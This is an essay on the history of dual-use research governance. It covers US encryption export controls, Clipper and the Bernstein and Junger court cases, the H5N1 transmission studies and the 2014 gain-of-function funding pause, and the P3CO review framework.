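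By the early 1990s an ordinary personal computer could run strong encryption. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for illegal export and closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to give the public strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. Telephones would contain Clipper, a chip with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with a warrant could obtain the two halves, decrypt the field and listen to the call.

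In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a criminal could use the cipher in the Escrowed Encryption Standard without weakening the cipher or giving the government access. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, to test whether the field meant for police access was genuine. A user could try random fields until one passed, and the call would go ahead even though the field contained nothing the police could use. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* reports that this took about 42 minutes on average with the equipment Blaze tested. The delay made the method awkward for telephone calls, but much less so for e-mail.

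Clipper would probably have failed anyway. Foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones whose keys the American government held, and criminals could buy something else. Some researchers supported it, including Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who helped review the secret cipher for the government and argued that society should preserve court-ordered wiretaps. The computing profession's main society also took that view seriously. Its panel report, ACM (1994), gave law enforcement and national security a chapter each, as well as one on privacy.

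Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, for an independent review, which appeared in 1996. The committee recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It wanted export controls kept but relaxed step by step, with products using 56-bit DES easy to export. It also advised the government to test key escrow, the principle behind Clipper, on its own communications before promoting it to others. Although 13 of its 16 members had received classified briefings, the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without secret information. This weakened the claim that critics would change their minds if they knew what the NSA knew, which critics had found hard to answer.

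### What 40 and 56 bits meant

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2^*n* possible keys and each extra bit doubles the number. From 1992 companies could fairly easily get permission to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, while longer keys usually needed an individual licence. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities and a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion:

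2^56 ÷ 2^40 = 2^16 = 65,536

A group of computers that can try every 40-bit key in three and a half hours would need 65,536 times as long, or about 26 years, to try every 56-bit key. Between 1995 and 1998, researchers and volunteers showed in public how quickly computers were making the longer search practical.

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French researcher | 8 days |
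| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers in the DESCHALL project | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | Volunteers in distributed.net | About 40 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | A machine built for the Electronic Frontier Foundation | 56 hours |

The last machine cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. A foreign bank that bought the export version of an American program therefore had very little protection from a determined thief. But Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, pointed out that thousands of computers had worked for months in the 1997 search to read one message, which no police department could do during an investigation. Both points were sound, so 56-bit keys satisfied nobody for long.

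### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three men challenged the controls in court. One of them, the engineer Philip Karn, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that it did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and officials classified it as a munition.

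In March 1996, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected Karn's case in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive put on the munitions list. He also rejected the free-speech claim, because the restriction was content-neutral and passed the test the Supreme Court had set in a 1968 case about burning draft cards. That test permits a rule with an incidental effect on speech if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more than it needs to. The distinction between book and diskette had more basis than Karn suggested, since someone had to type or scan the printed code without errors, but any foreign intelligence service could have done that. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the rules changed, without deciding whether Richey was right.

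Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fixed-length value that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because anyone could build a cipher around such a function, as Snuffle showed. He asked the State Department whether he could publish the source code, a paper on the method and a set of instructions in English. The department said he needed a licence for all three, and withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

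Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment, the first such ruling according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She then held that the State Department's licensing rules, which required official permission before publication, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in December 1996, and in August 1997 Patel found the new rules invalid as well.

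In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the district court's ruling that the First Amendment protected cryptographers' source code. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. Cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for colleagues to test. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that expression does not lose its protection because it also has a useful function, and that speech should not lose protection just because computers would soon obey spoken commands.

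Judge Betty Fletcher's 1999 ruling in Bernstein v. Department of Justice was narrower than is often claimed. The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence on the vague ground of national security or foreign policy, that the time limit no longer applied once officials referred an application to the president, and that no court could review a refusal. The panel did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes.

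Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to encrypt messages and have no interest in reading it. He therefore saw exporting code as similar to supplying a tool, and thought Bernstein could challenge the rules only as they applied to his own academic work. Nelson was probably right about most users, but the government had offered no evidence to rebut the many experts who testified that cryptographers communicate in code.

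Peter Junger taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* records that he also worried whether he could admit foreign students to his class. The Commerce Department told him he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy containing controlled code. He lost in the trial court. The AAUP, an association of university professors, supported his appeal and argued that code most clearly deserves protection when scholars use it to communicate.

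In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial court's decision. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They said that what the code does matters only when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them. The court added that national security could outweigh free speech, and returned the case to the trial court to consider under the new export rules.

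### What remained binding

*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* produced no binding ruling against the export controls, although popular accounts often credit the courts with striking them down because code is speech. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel's opinion in the case so that a larger group of judges could rehear it. The government then changed its rules, and the court sent the case back in April 2000 without a new decision. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel held that he lacked standing to challenge them. Her earlier opinions still stand, but a trial judge's opinions do not bind other courts.

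*Junger* is still precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee). It established that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export controls violated that protection. In 2001 another federal appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that code is speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because of what the program did. Source code also suited the doctrine because people read it, unlike the weights of an AI model.

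The regulations of 14 January 2000 changed more in practice. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption with keys of any length to private customers almost everywhere, usually after a technical review. Companies could also export widely available retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post publicly available source code on the internet if they charged no fee or royalty for commercial use and told the bureau where to find it.

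Exporters still needed licences to sell many products to foreign governments, had to report some sales, and could not supply seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. That October, another rule removed the waiting period and the special treatment of government customers for exports to a group of favoured countries, including the members of the European Union.

### Why the controls fell

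The courts seem to deserve some credit for the new policy. The White House announced it on 16 September 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein, and its exemption for public source code came close to what he and Junger had asked for. But no final judgment forced the government to act, and Patel's order against the old rules had been on hold throughout the appeal. The larger part of the change was allowing companies to sell finished products abroad, a right that none of the three suits had won.

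Software companies wanted that right. The industry heavily backed a bill to relax the controls, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored it. When the Bureau of Export Administration invited comments on the January rule, the 19 commenters it listed included IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard and Citigroup, as well as several trade associations. No university or scientific society was on the list. The comments came too late to have caused the rule, but they show who was following it most closely.

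Foreign competition made the companies' case hard to refuse. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. In the January rule, the government promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. But the foreign products were not necessarily widely used. American programs dominated the market, so weak export versions probably kept a good deal of foreign traffic readable for several years, which suggests that the controls achieved something while they lasted.

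Researchers' own influence was greatest in 1977 and 1978, when they had no large industry behind them and kept the freedom to publish papers mainly because newspapers and scientific journals took their side. Hellman concluded that academics could win as long as the argument took place in public. But researchers lost over DES, and the controls on software outlasted the Meyer letter by more than two decades. Later they supplied the evidence that others used, such as Blaze's finding and the broken keys. The free-speech argument also brought them allies with little else in common. The American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Free Congress Foundation and the National Association of Manufacturers joined the same brief for Bernstein.

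Industry and foreign competition probably freed commercial products from export controls, while researchers and their lawyers probably did most to free published code. Without the companies, the government might have exempted academic code and kept the other controls.

### The law-enforcement reply

Police and intelligence officials maintained that this victory did real harm. Louis Freeh, director of the FBI, told Congress in 1997 that unbreakable encryption would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism. He cited Ramzi Yousef, who had plotted to blow up American airliners over the Pacific and kept encrypted files about the plot on his laptop. The National Research Council's committee accepted that encryption would make some investigations harder, but judged that its wider use would prevent more crime than it concealed. The committee recommended helping the police develop new technical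 skills.

Encryption seems to have done little damage to ordinary policing at first, when few people used it. The federal courts' annual wiretap report for 2000 recorded 22 wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption, and they were able to read the communications in every case. The report does not cover foreign intelligence, which was the NSA's main concern, and it may miss cases in which police did not seek a warrant because they expected the line to be unreadable. The FBI complained more strongly after messaging services began encrypting by default, more than a decade later.

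Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the researchers' ideas had spread much more slowly than he expected because there was essentially no demand for encryption outside governments. Less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected, and the harm to national security was less dramatic than he had feared. His priorities had also changed. After the theft of F-35 fighter design data, he said, he would have asked how soon the researchers could provide encryption good enough to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. Hellman was less comfortable about his own part. He said he would still have done most of what he did, but that he had decided what he wanted first and justified it afterwards.

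## Bird flu experiments and the 2014 funding pause

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. People caught it from birds, and it did not spread easily between humans. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus.

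Flu experts had disagreed about whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, and the two studies suggested that it could. But anyone with the right skills might use the papers to make a virus that could start a pandemic. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

### Redaction, moratorium and reversal

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The journals' editors asked for a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let others make the viruses, and that only vetted experts see the full papers.

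In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Wendy Barclay, a flu virologist at Imperial College London, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to joint letter in Nature and Science*. She said the pause would give ethicists and the media time to join the debate, but also that no other group understood the implications as intensely as flu researchers did. The flu researchers already had their results when they stopped, whereas the biologists of 1974 had asked colleagues to stop before doing the experiments that worried them.

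The World Health Organization (WHO) brought H5N1 researchers together in February. They agreed that the moratorium should last longer than 60 days. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and then revised their papers. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

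The board's majority and minority read Fouchier's data differently. The majority thought his virus did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not soon help anyone cause harm. The minority thought the virus spread as he claimed and seemed as dangerous as ordinary H5N1, and they doubted that countries with H5N1 outbreaks could make much use of the findings. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said later that the first version of the paper had led members to believe the airborne virus was lethal. The board therefore changed its advice partly because it had learned more about the virus, but also because it worried that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding public health information.

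The members had fewer options in March than in December. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported that officials had in effect ruled out redaction, leaving a choice between full publication and none. Officials had concluded that they could not quickly set up a secure way to share the details with selected experts, and might not be able to do so at all.

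One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained to NIH in a letter that soon leaked. He wrote that the meeting's agenda and speakers were designed to produce the result that followed, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. His main evidence was that the experts who told the board how hard it would be to repeat the experiments did the same kind of research and had a stake in the decision. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his other complaints, including that a classified security briefing was nearly useless. Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News. He predicted the same argument over the next paper, because Fouchier had told the meeting about another result that raised the same concerns.

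Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting and had not commented, and that NIH had no record of his suggesting other experts. She also said that the board's own members were experts chosen for their impartiality. That does not fully answer Osterholm, since the members had relied on the invited specialists for technical advice. But two of the dissenters, Osterholm and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, knew the subject well and had put their case to colleagues, so the majority was aware of their arguments when it voted.

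The researchers ended their moratorium in January 2013, after a year. Shortly afterwards, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, published seven criteria for funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. Two required that the virus could plausibly arise in nature and that no safer method could answer the same question. Simon Wain-Hobson, who studied HIV at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, objected that flu researchers had decided when to resume without input from funders, governments or international bodies. That December, 56 scientists asked the president of the European Commission for an analysis of the risks and benefits, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022).

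### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had no law for blocking a scientific paper, so it used export controls, as the American government had done with cryptography. European Union rules required a licence to send certain sensitive technology abroad but exempted fundamental research. Officials told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his revised paper to *Science*.

In April 2012 Fouchier said he would never apply for an export licence to publish his H5N1 study, because he did not want to set a precedent, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He faced up to six years in prison if he published without one. He soon applied, and the government granted the licence the same month. Erasmus then went to court to establish that he had never needed it.

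A district court sided with the government in September 2013. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that the court held that judges should read exemptions from the rules strictly, and that scientists had no right to decide whether their own work was basic research. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in mid-2015 without ruling on that question. The judges said the lower court should never have heard the case because Erasmus already had its licence. A researcher who wanted to test the rule would have to sue after being refused a licence, or instead of applying for one.

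Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, discussed the case in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He observed that Fouchier called the work fundamental when arguing about the licence, but elsewhere said it was meant to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Both descriptions could be true, but the export rules required officials to choose one. Gieryn had noticed the same shift in how the Corson panel treated basic and applied science.

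Van der Bruggen also noted that Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, adopted in 2007, and had consulted the code when he planned the project. He did not think Fouchier had broken it. The code was meant to make scientists think about misuse, and they could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable. The academy wanted a permanent independent commission that scientists could ask for advice, but the government decided in October 2014 that its own offices had enough expertise.

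### Two statements in July 2014

In the summer of 2014, a series of accidents at American government laboratories shifted the debate from bioterrorism to safety. About 75 employees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. Officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory, and the CDC had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they happened at institutions the public expected to be among the safest in the world.

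On 14 July a group of 18 people calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group (2014) published a statement on "potential pandemic pathogens", meaning new strains that might be both dangerous to people and able to spread among them. The group said researchers should curtail experiments creating such pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment of the risks and benefits, and a comparison with safer methods. It suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Its members included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, Osterholm, Relman, Imperiale and the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts, as well as specialists in law and ethics.

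Two weeks later another group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and needed to do so to understand disease. The group emphasized well-run laboratories "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments that are done". It argued that risks and benefits were hard to weigh accurately because the results of such research were often unexpected and took years to accumulate. It also said that Asilomar was a poor model because work on dangerous pathogens was already heavily regulated in 2014, unlike recombinant DNA work in 1975.

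CIDRAP News' *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reported that the statement had 36 original signatories and gained 13 more supporters within two days. Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed, as did other well-known virologists such as Vincent Racaniello, Peter Palese and Christian Drosten. Paul Duprex of Boston University, one of the organisers, said they had felt a need to answer people who were frightening the public. The statement listed defending the reputation of microbiology among the group's aims.

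Both groups wanted a meeting, but they disagreed about who should run it and what should happen to the experiments in the meantime. Scientists for Science proposed a neutral host, such as the National Academy of Sciences or the American Society for Microbiology. The academy was a plausible choice, but the society was harder to see as neutral because it had to answer to members who did the research.

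Imperiale signed both statements. He and Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who signed only the Cambridge one, wrote in a comment collected in NIH's *Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2016) that they saw important benefits in the research but worried about its safety and wanted a discussion. They added that neither had ever supported a moratorium. Fewer people therefore wanted the experiments stopped than the list of Cambridge signatories suggests, and some microbiologists did not fully accept either group's position.

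### The funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would stop new funding for some gain-of-function research while it worked out a policy. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe and often fatal respiratory diseases. It applied to projects "reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The government also asked researchers with existing grants, and those without federal money, to stop such work voluntarily. Surveillance, vaccine development and most studies of natural strains could continue. Akst reported in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that Francis Collins, the director of NIH, said the research helped prepare for pandemics but that its risks "need to be understood better".

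Early counts of the affected projects differed. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre in Baltimore, wrote that 18 NIH projects might meet the definition of research covered by the pause, while Imperiale and Casadevall referred to two dozen studies. NIH later let some of the projects resume.

In their comment, Imperiale and Casadevall asked why the government had stopped the work before holding the discussion meant to decide whether to stop it. NSABB could have spent the two years since the H5N1 papers on the question, but it had not met. They also thought the wording of the pause was too vague. Flu viruses and coronaviruses mutate whenever anyone grows them, so a cautious scientist could "reasonably anticipate" a gain of function in almost any experiment. They suggested judging a project by its intent.

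Their best example was research on MERS and SARS in rodents. Scientists needed infected mice to test drugs and vaccines, and often had to adapt the virus to mice first. The pause covered this work, even though viruses adapted to another species often become weaker in humans. Imperiale and Casadevall warned that students would move to other subjects and not come back. They also noted that the pause had no end date and feared that it would drag on, and it lasted more than three years.

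Other scientists wanted the government to go further. Steven Salzberg, a Johns Hopkins computational biologist who had helped found a project to sequence flu genomes, told NSABB that the experiments had not helped anyone predict the evolution of flu or design a vaccine, and asked for a permanent ban. Salzberg worked on flu himself, so ignorance of the field does not explain his opposition, though a ban would have hurt him much less than Fouchier.

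### One in a thousand, or once in 33 billion years

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published soon after the pause began, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated how likely a flu experiment was to start a pandemic by accident. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker would become infected by the chance that the infection would spread worldwide.

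For the first number, they used accident reports from American laboratories handling the most closely regulated pathogens. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported 4 infections over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second number, simple models of a flu outbreak gave a range of 5% to 60%.

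0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01% per laboratory-year

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or roughly 0.1% per laboratory-year

Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. At those rates, with the world's population then at about 7 billion, a pandemic that killed between 1% and 60% of those infected would cause about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The paper gives the low end as 2 million, apparently by mistake, since its later figures fit 17 million.) Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied deaths by probability and estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high, including that the laboratories might be safer than average and that viruses that spread in ferrets might not spread in people.

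Fouchier replied in January 2015 with figures for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. People with access to the laboratories had worked a total of 70,000 person-years, and none of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infections at less than 1 in that time. He then lowered this rate for each precaution at Erasmus, including airtight cabinets, vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine. He estimated that, with ten people working there, an infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

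His result is about 39 million times lower than theirs. Both calculations start from the same accident reports and the same 5% to 60% range for onward spread, so the whole gap comes from his adjustments.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Counts fewer than 1 viral infection instead of 4 infections of any kind | 4 times |
| Counts ten workers instead of an average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 times |
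| Better equipment, training and working practices | 10 times |
| Vaccination prevents 65% of infections | 2.9 times |
| Antiviral drugs prevent 80% of the rest | 5 times |
| Vaccinated and treated workers release less virus | 100 times |
| Quarantine prevents contact with other people | 100 times |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 times |

Lower virus release and quarantine together account for a 10,000-fold reduction in risk, but both depend heavily on somebody noticing the accident in time. If one infected worker in a hundred did not notice the accident and went home as usual, those cases would cause nearly all the remaining risk, and the two measures would reduce the overall risk only about 100-fold.

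Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) made a similar objection in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*. Investigators often could not find the cause of past laboratory infections, which suggests that nobody had noticed the accident. In all three recent CDC incidents, staff moved dangerous material out of its containment laboratory believing it was harmless. People exposed this way would probably be in another building, with no special vaccine and no reason to quarantine. Clinical data suggested that even prompt treatment would reduce a worker's infectiousness only five- to eightfold, much less than Fouchier's hundredfold.

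They also disputed Fouchier's starting point. When an event has not occurred in *n* years of observation, a standard statistical rule gives 3/*n* as a plausible upper limit for its yearly rate. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15% per laboratory-year, not far below their original 0.2%. High-containment laboratories in several other countries had recorded viral infections. Some of the workers behind the original figure had also been vaccinated, so Fouchier was partly counting the protection from vaccination twice.

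Fouchier was right that an average of American laboratories is a poor guide to one with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff. His factor of 10 for equipment and training was an assumption, as he admitted, but they very probably reduce the risk to some degree. However, his final estimate of once in 33 billion years is unreliable because it requires every precaution to work almost independently of the others, and one careless mistake can defeat several at once. The real risk at Erasmus was probably well below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and far above Fouchier's estimate, though neither paper shows where it fell between them. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range may fit better if less careful laboratories take up the same experiments.

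Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors with no personal stake in the outcome. Fouchier disclosed that NIH and the European Union funded his work on flu transmission. Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly called for restrictions, so they were not neutral either, although their grants did not depend on the outcome.

### Surveillance and vaccines

Fouchier also argued that nature was far more likely than a laboratory to cause the next pandemic. Flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, which implies a chance of roughly 3% each year, at least 30 times the critics' estimate for one laboratory. That comparison favours the experiments only if they make natural pandemics rarer or less deadly, and if that benefit outweighs the risk the experiments add.

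Defenders of the experiments said that once researchers know which genetic changes helped a virus spread among ferrets, health officials can look for the same changes in viruses from birds and people. CDC scientists reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia partly because H5N1 samples there carried such changes, and that they had recognized the danger of H7N9, another bird flu, from similar markers. Other researchers said the findings helped them choose which strains to use for vaccines prepared in advance.

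Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that officials used the findings but saw no evidence that this had improved their decisions. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. The 2009 pandemic flu virus lacked one mutation that experts had long treated as a warning sign. Some later samples carried it, but it made them neither more dangerous nor more contagious. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began, so nobody had a past success to check the predictions against.

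They also pointed out that if viruses adapted to ferrets were probably harmless to humans, as Fouchier argued, the experiments were safer but their results were a worse guide to human pandemics. If only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to people, the accident risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, but officials who relied on the findings would be preparing for a strain that was harmless to people three times out of four. A warning that is right one time in four could still be useful if officials would otherwise do worse, but neither side had data on that.

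The studies showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which safer methods could not have proved. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that this mattered much in practice, because governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the studies, and the two saw no change in planning afterwards. They also argued that the chance of unexpected discoveries is a reason to fund science, but not to choose these experiments over safer work that might produce such discoveries for the same money. Defenders could answer these objections better for coronaviruses adapted to mice, which were directly useful for testing drugs, than for flu transmission in ferrets.

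### What the pause achieved

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Before then, NSABB commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and a paper on ethics, the National Academies held two symposia, and NSABB made its recommendations in 2016. HHS replaced the pause with a framework, known as P3CO, for reviewing individual projects before funding them.

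In CIDRAP News' *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Lipsitch called the framework a small step forward. It required that no equally effective and safer method could answer the scientist's question, but he thought researchers could meet that condition by asking a question that only a dangerous experiment could answer. Inglesby would have liked to see the review working before the pause ended. Osterholm believed laboratories could do the work safely, but he was still concerned that nobody had decided what they should publish, the problem that had started the dispute in 2011.

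Kawaoka planned to propose experiments that he could not do during the pause, and Duprex was relieved that his colleagues finally had some clarity. The critics had obtained a formal review of the most dangerous proposals, a step flu researchers had not offered when they ended their own moratorium in 2013. The researchers had avoided a ban and could apply for federal money again, but some had lost three years of work.

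## The P3CO framework and the people who reviewed risky virus research, 2017–2024

When NIH resumed funding gain-of-function research in December 2017, the riskiest proposals had to pass an extra review. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) set out this procedure, known as P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight). Only three projects had gone through it by September 2022. That could mean that very little such research existed, or that officials were not sending it for review.

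### From application to decision

P3CO applied to proposals that a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely both to spread easily and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. "Enhanced" meant someone had increased its ability to spread or cause disease. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. The framework also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and work to develop or produce vaccines.

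When a university virologist applied for a grant from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in such work, other scientists first judged the proposal's scientific merit, as they do for any NIH grant. A NIAID programme officer then checked whether P3CO might apply, and a committee within the institute decided whether to refer the proposal to HHS. The framework gave the virologist and the university no defined role in this decision.

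HHS then convened a review group meant to cover fields from biosafety and biodefence to law and ethics. The group applied eight criteria. Among other things, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, the benefits had to justify the risks, the question had to be one that no safer method could answer equally well, and the laboratory had to be able to do the work safely. If a proposal failed any criterion, the group had to advise against funding it.

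NIAID did not have to take the advice. It made the final decision, wrote any safety conditions into the grant and checked that the researchers met them. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked why, HHS officials replied that the National Security Council had determined that only the agency awarding a grant could decide on it and set its conditions (GAO, *Public Health Preparedness*, 2023). NIAID decided both which proposals HHS saw and what to do with the advice.

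The public saw little of the review process. HHS published a description of a reviewed project only after the funding agency had decided to fund it, so a rejected proposal would probably have remained unknown. HHS did not name the reviewers or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials told GAO that publishing details of a review could expose applicants' intellectual property, and that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The review group's chair said its members were HHS officials with suitable technical expertise. If so, working virologists probably had more influence at the earlier stage, when outside scientists judged a proposal's merit, than on the panel.

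### Three projects

All three projects in HHS's public record concerned influenza. Two had passed scientific review in 2013, but the 2014 funding pause applied to them, and their money went to other work under the same grants. NIAID referred both to HHS in 2018. The review group accepted them with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and agreed that no safer method would work as well. NIAID released funding for both in 2019.

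HHS received the third project in 2019. The review panel accepted part of the work on condition that the researchers took extra precautions, but NIAID was more cautious and decided to fund only alternative methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. This was the only case in which NIAID departed from the panel's advice.

NIH had identified 21 projects affected by the 2014 pause, so three is a steep drop. Part of the drop comes from a change in the criteria, from a virus's effects in mammals under the pause to its danger to humans under P3CO.

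Research of this kind was also rare. According to Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity*, NIH was funding more than 50,000 projects a year. Fewer than 800 of them involved the pathogens and toxins on the government's dual-use list, and NIH had classed only ten of those as dual-use research of concern. By September 2022 the CDC had received no requests to fund work that P3CO would cover, and the Food and Drug Administration had funded none.

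A weakness of the definition was that research on a new virus could escape review simply because little was yet known about the virus. NIH officials told GAO that a grant for research on bat coronaviruses, later notorious because some of the money went to Wuhan, fell outside P3CO partly because nobody had shown that these viruses infected humans. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people.

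### What the auditors found

GAO judged P3CO by five tests it also applies to the oversight of nuclear safety and high-containment laboratories. An overseer should be able to carry out reviews, be open about its work and be independent of the people it oversees, and it should have enough technical expertise and the authority to enforce its rules. The auditors examined the two funded projects, interviewed ten specialists and found shortcomings in P3CO's openness and its ability to carry out reviews.

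Their main complaint was that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One specialist said that some people might take it to mean that a dangerous result was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials thought it was clear enough, although NIAID had written guidance telling its own staff to err on the side of including doubtful cases. But the HHS group could review only what a funding agency sent it, so it had no way to find out what NIAID had not sent.

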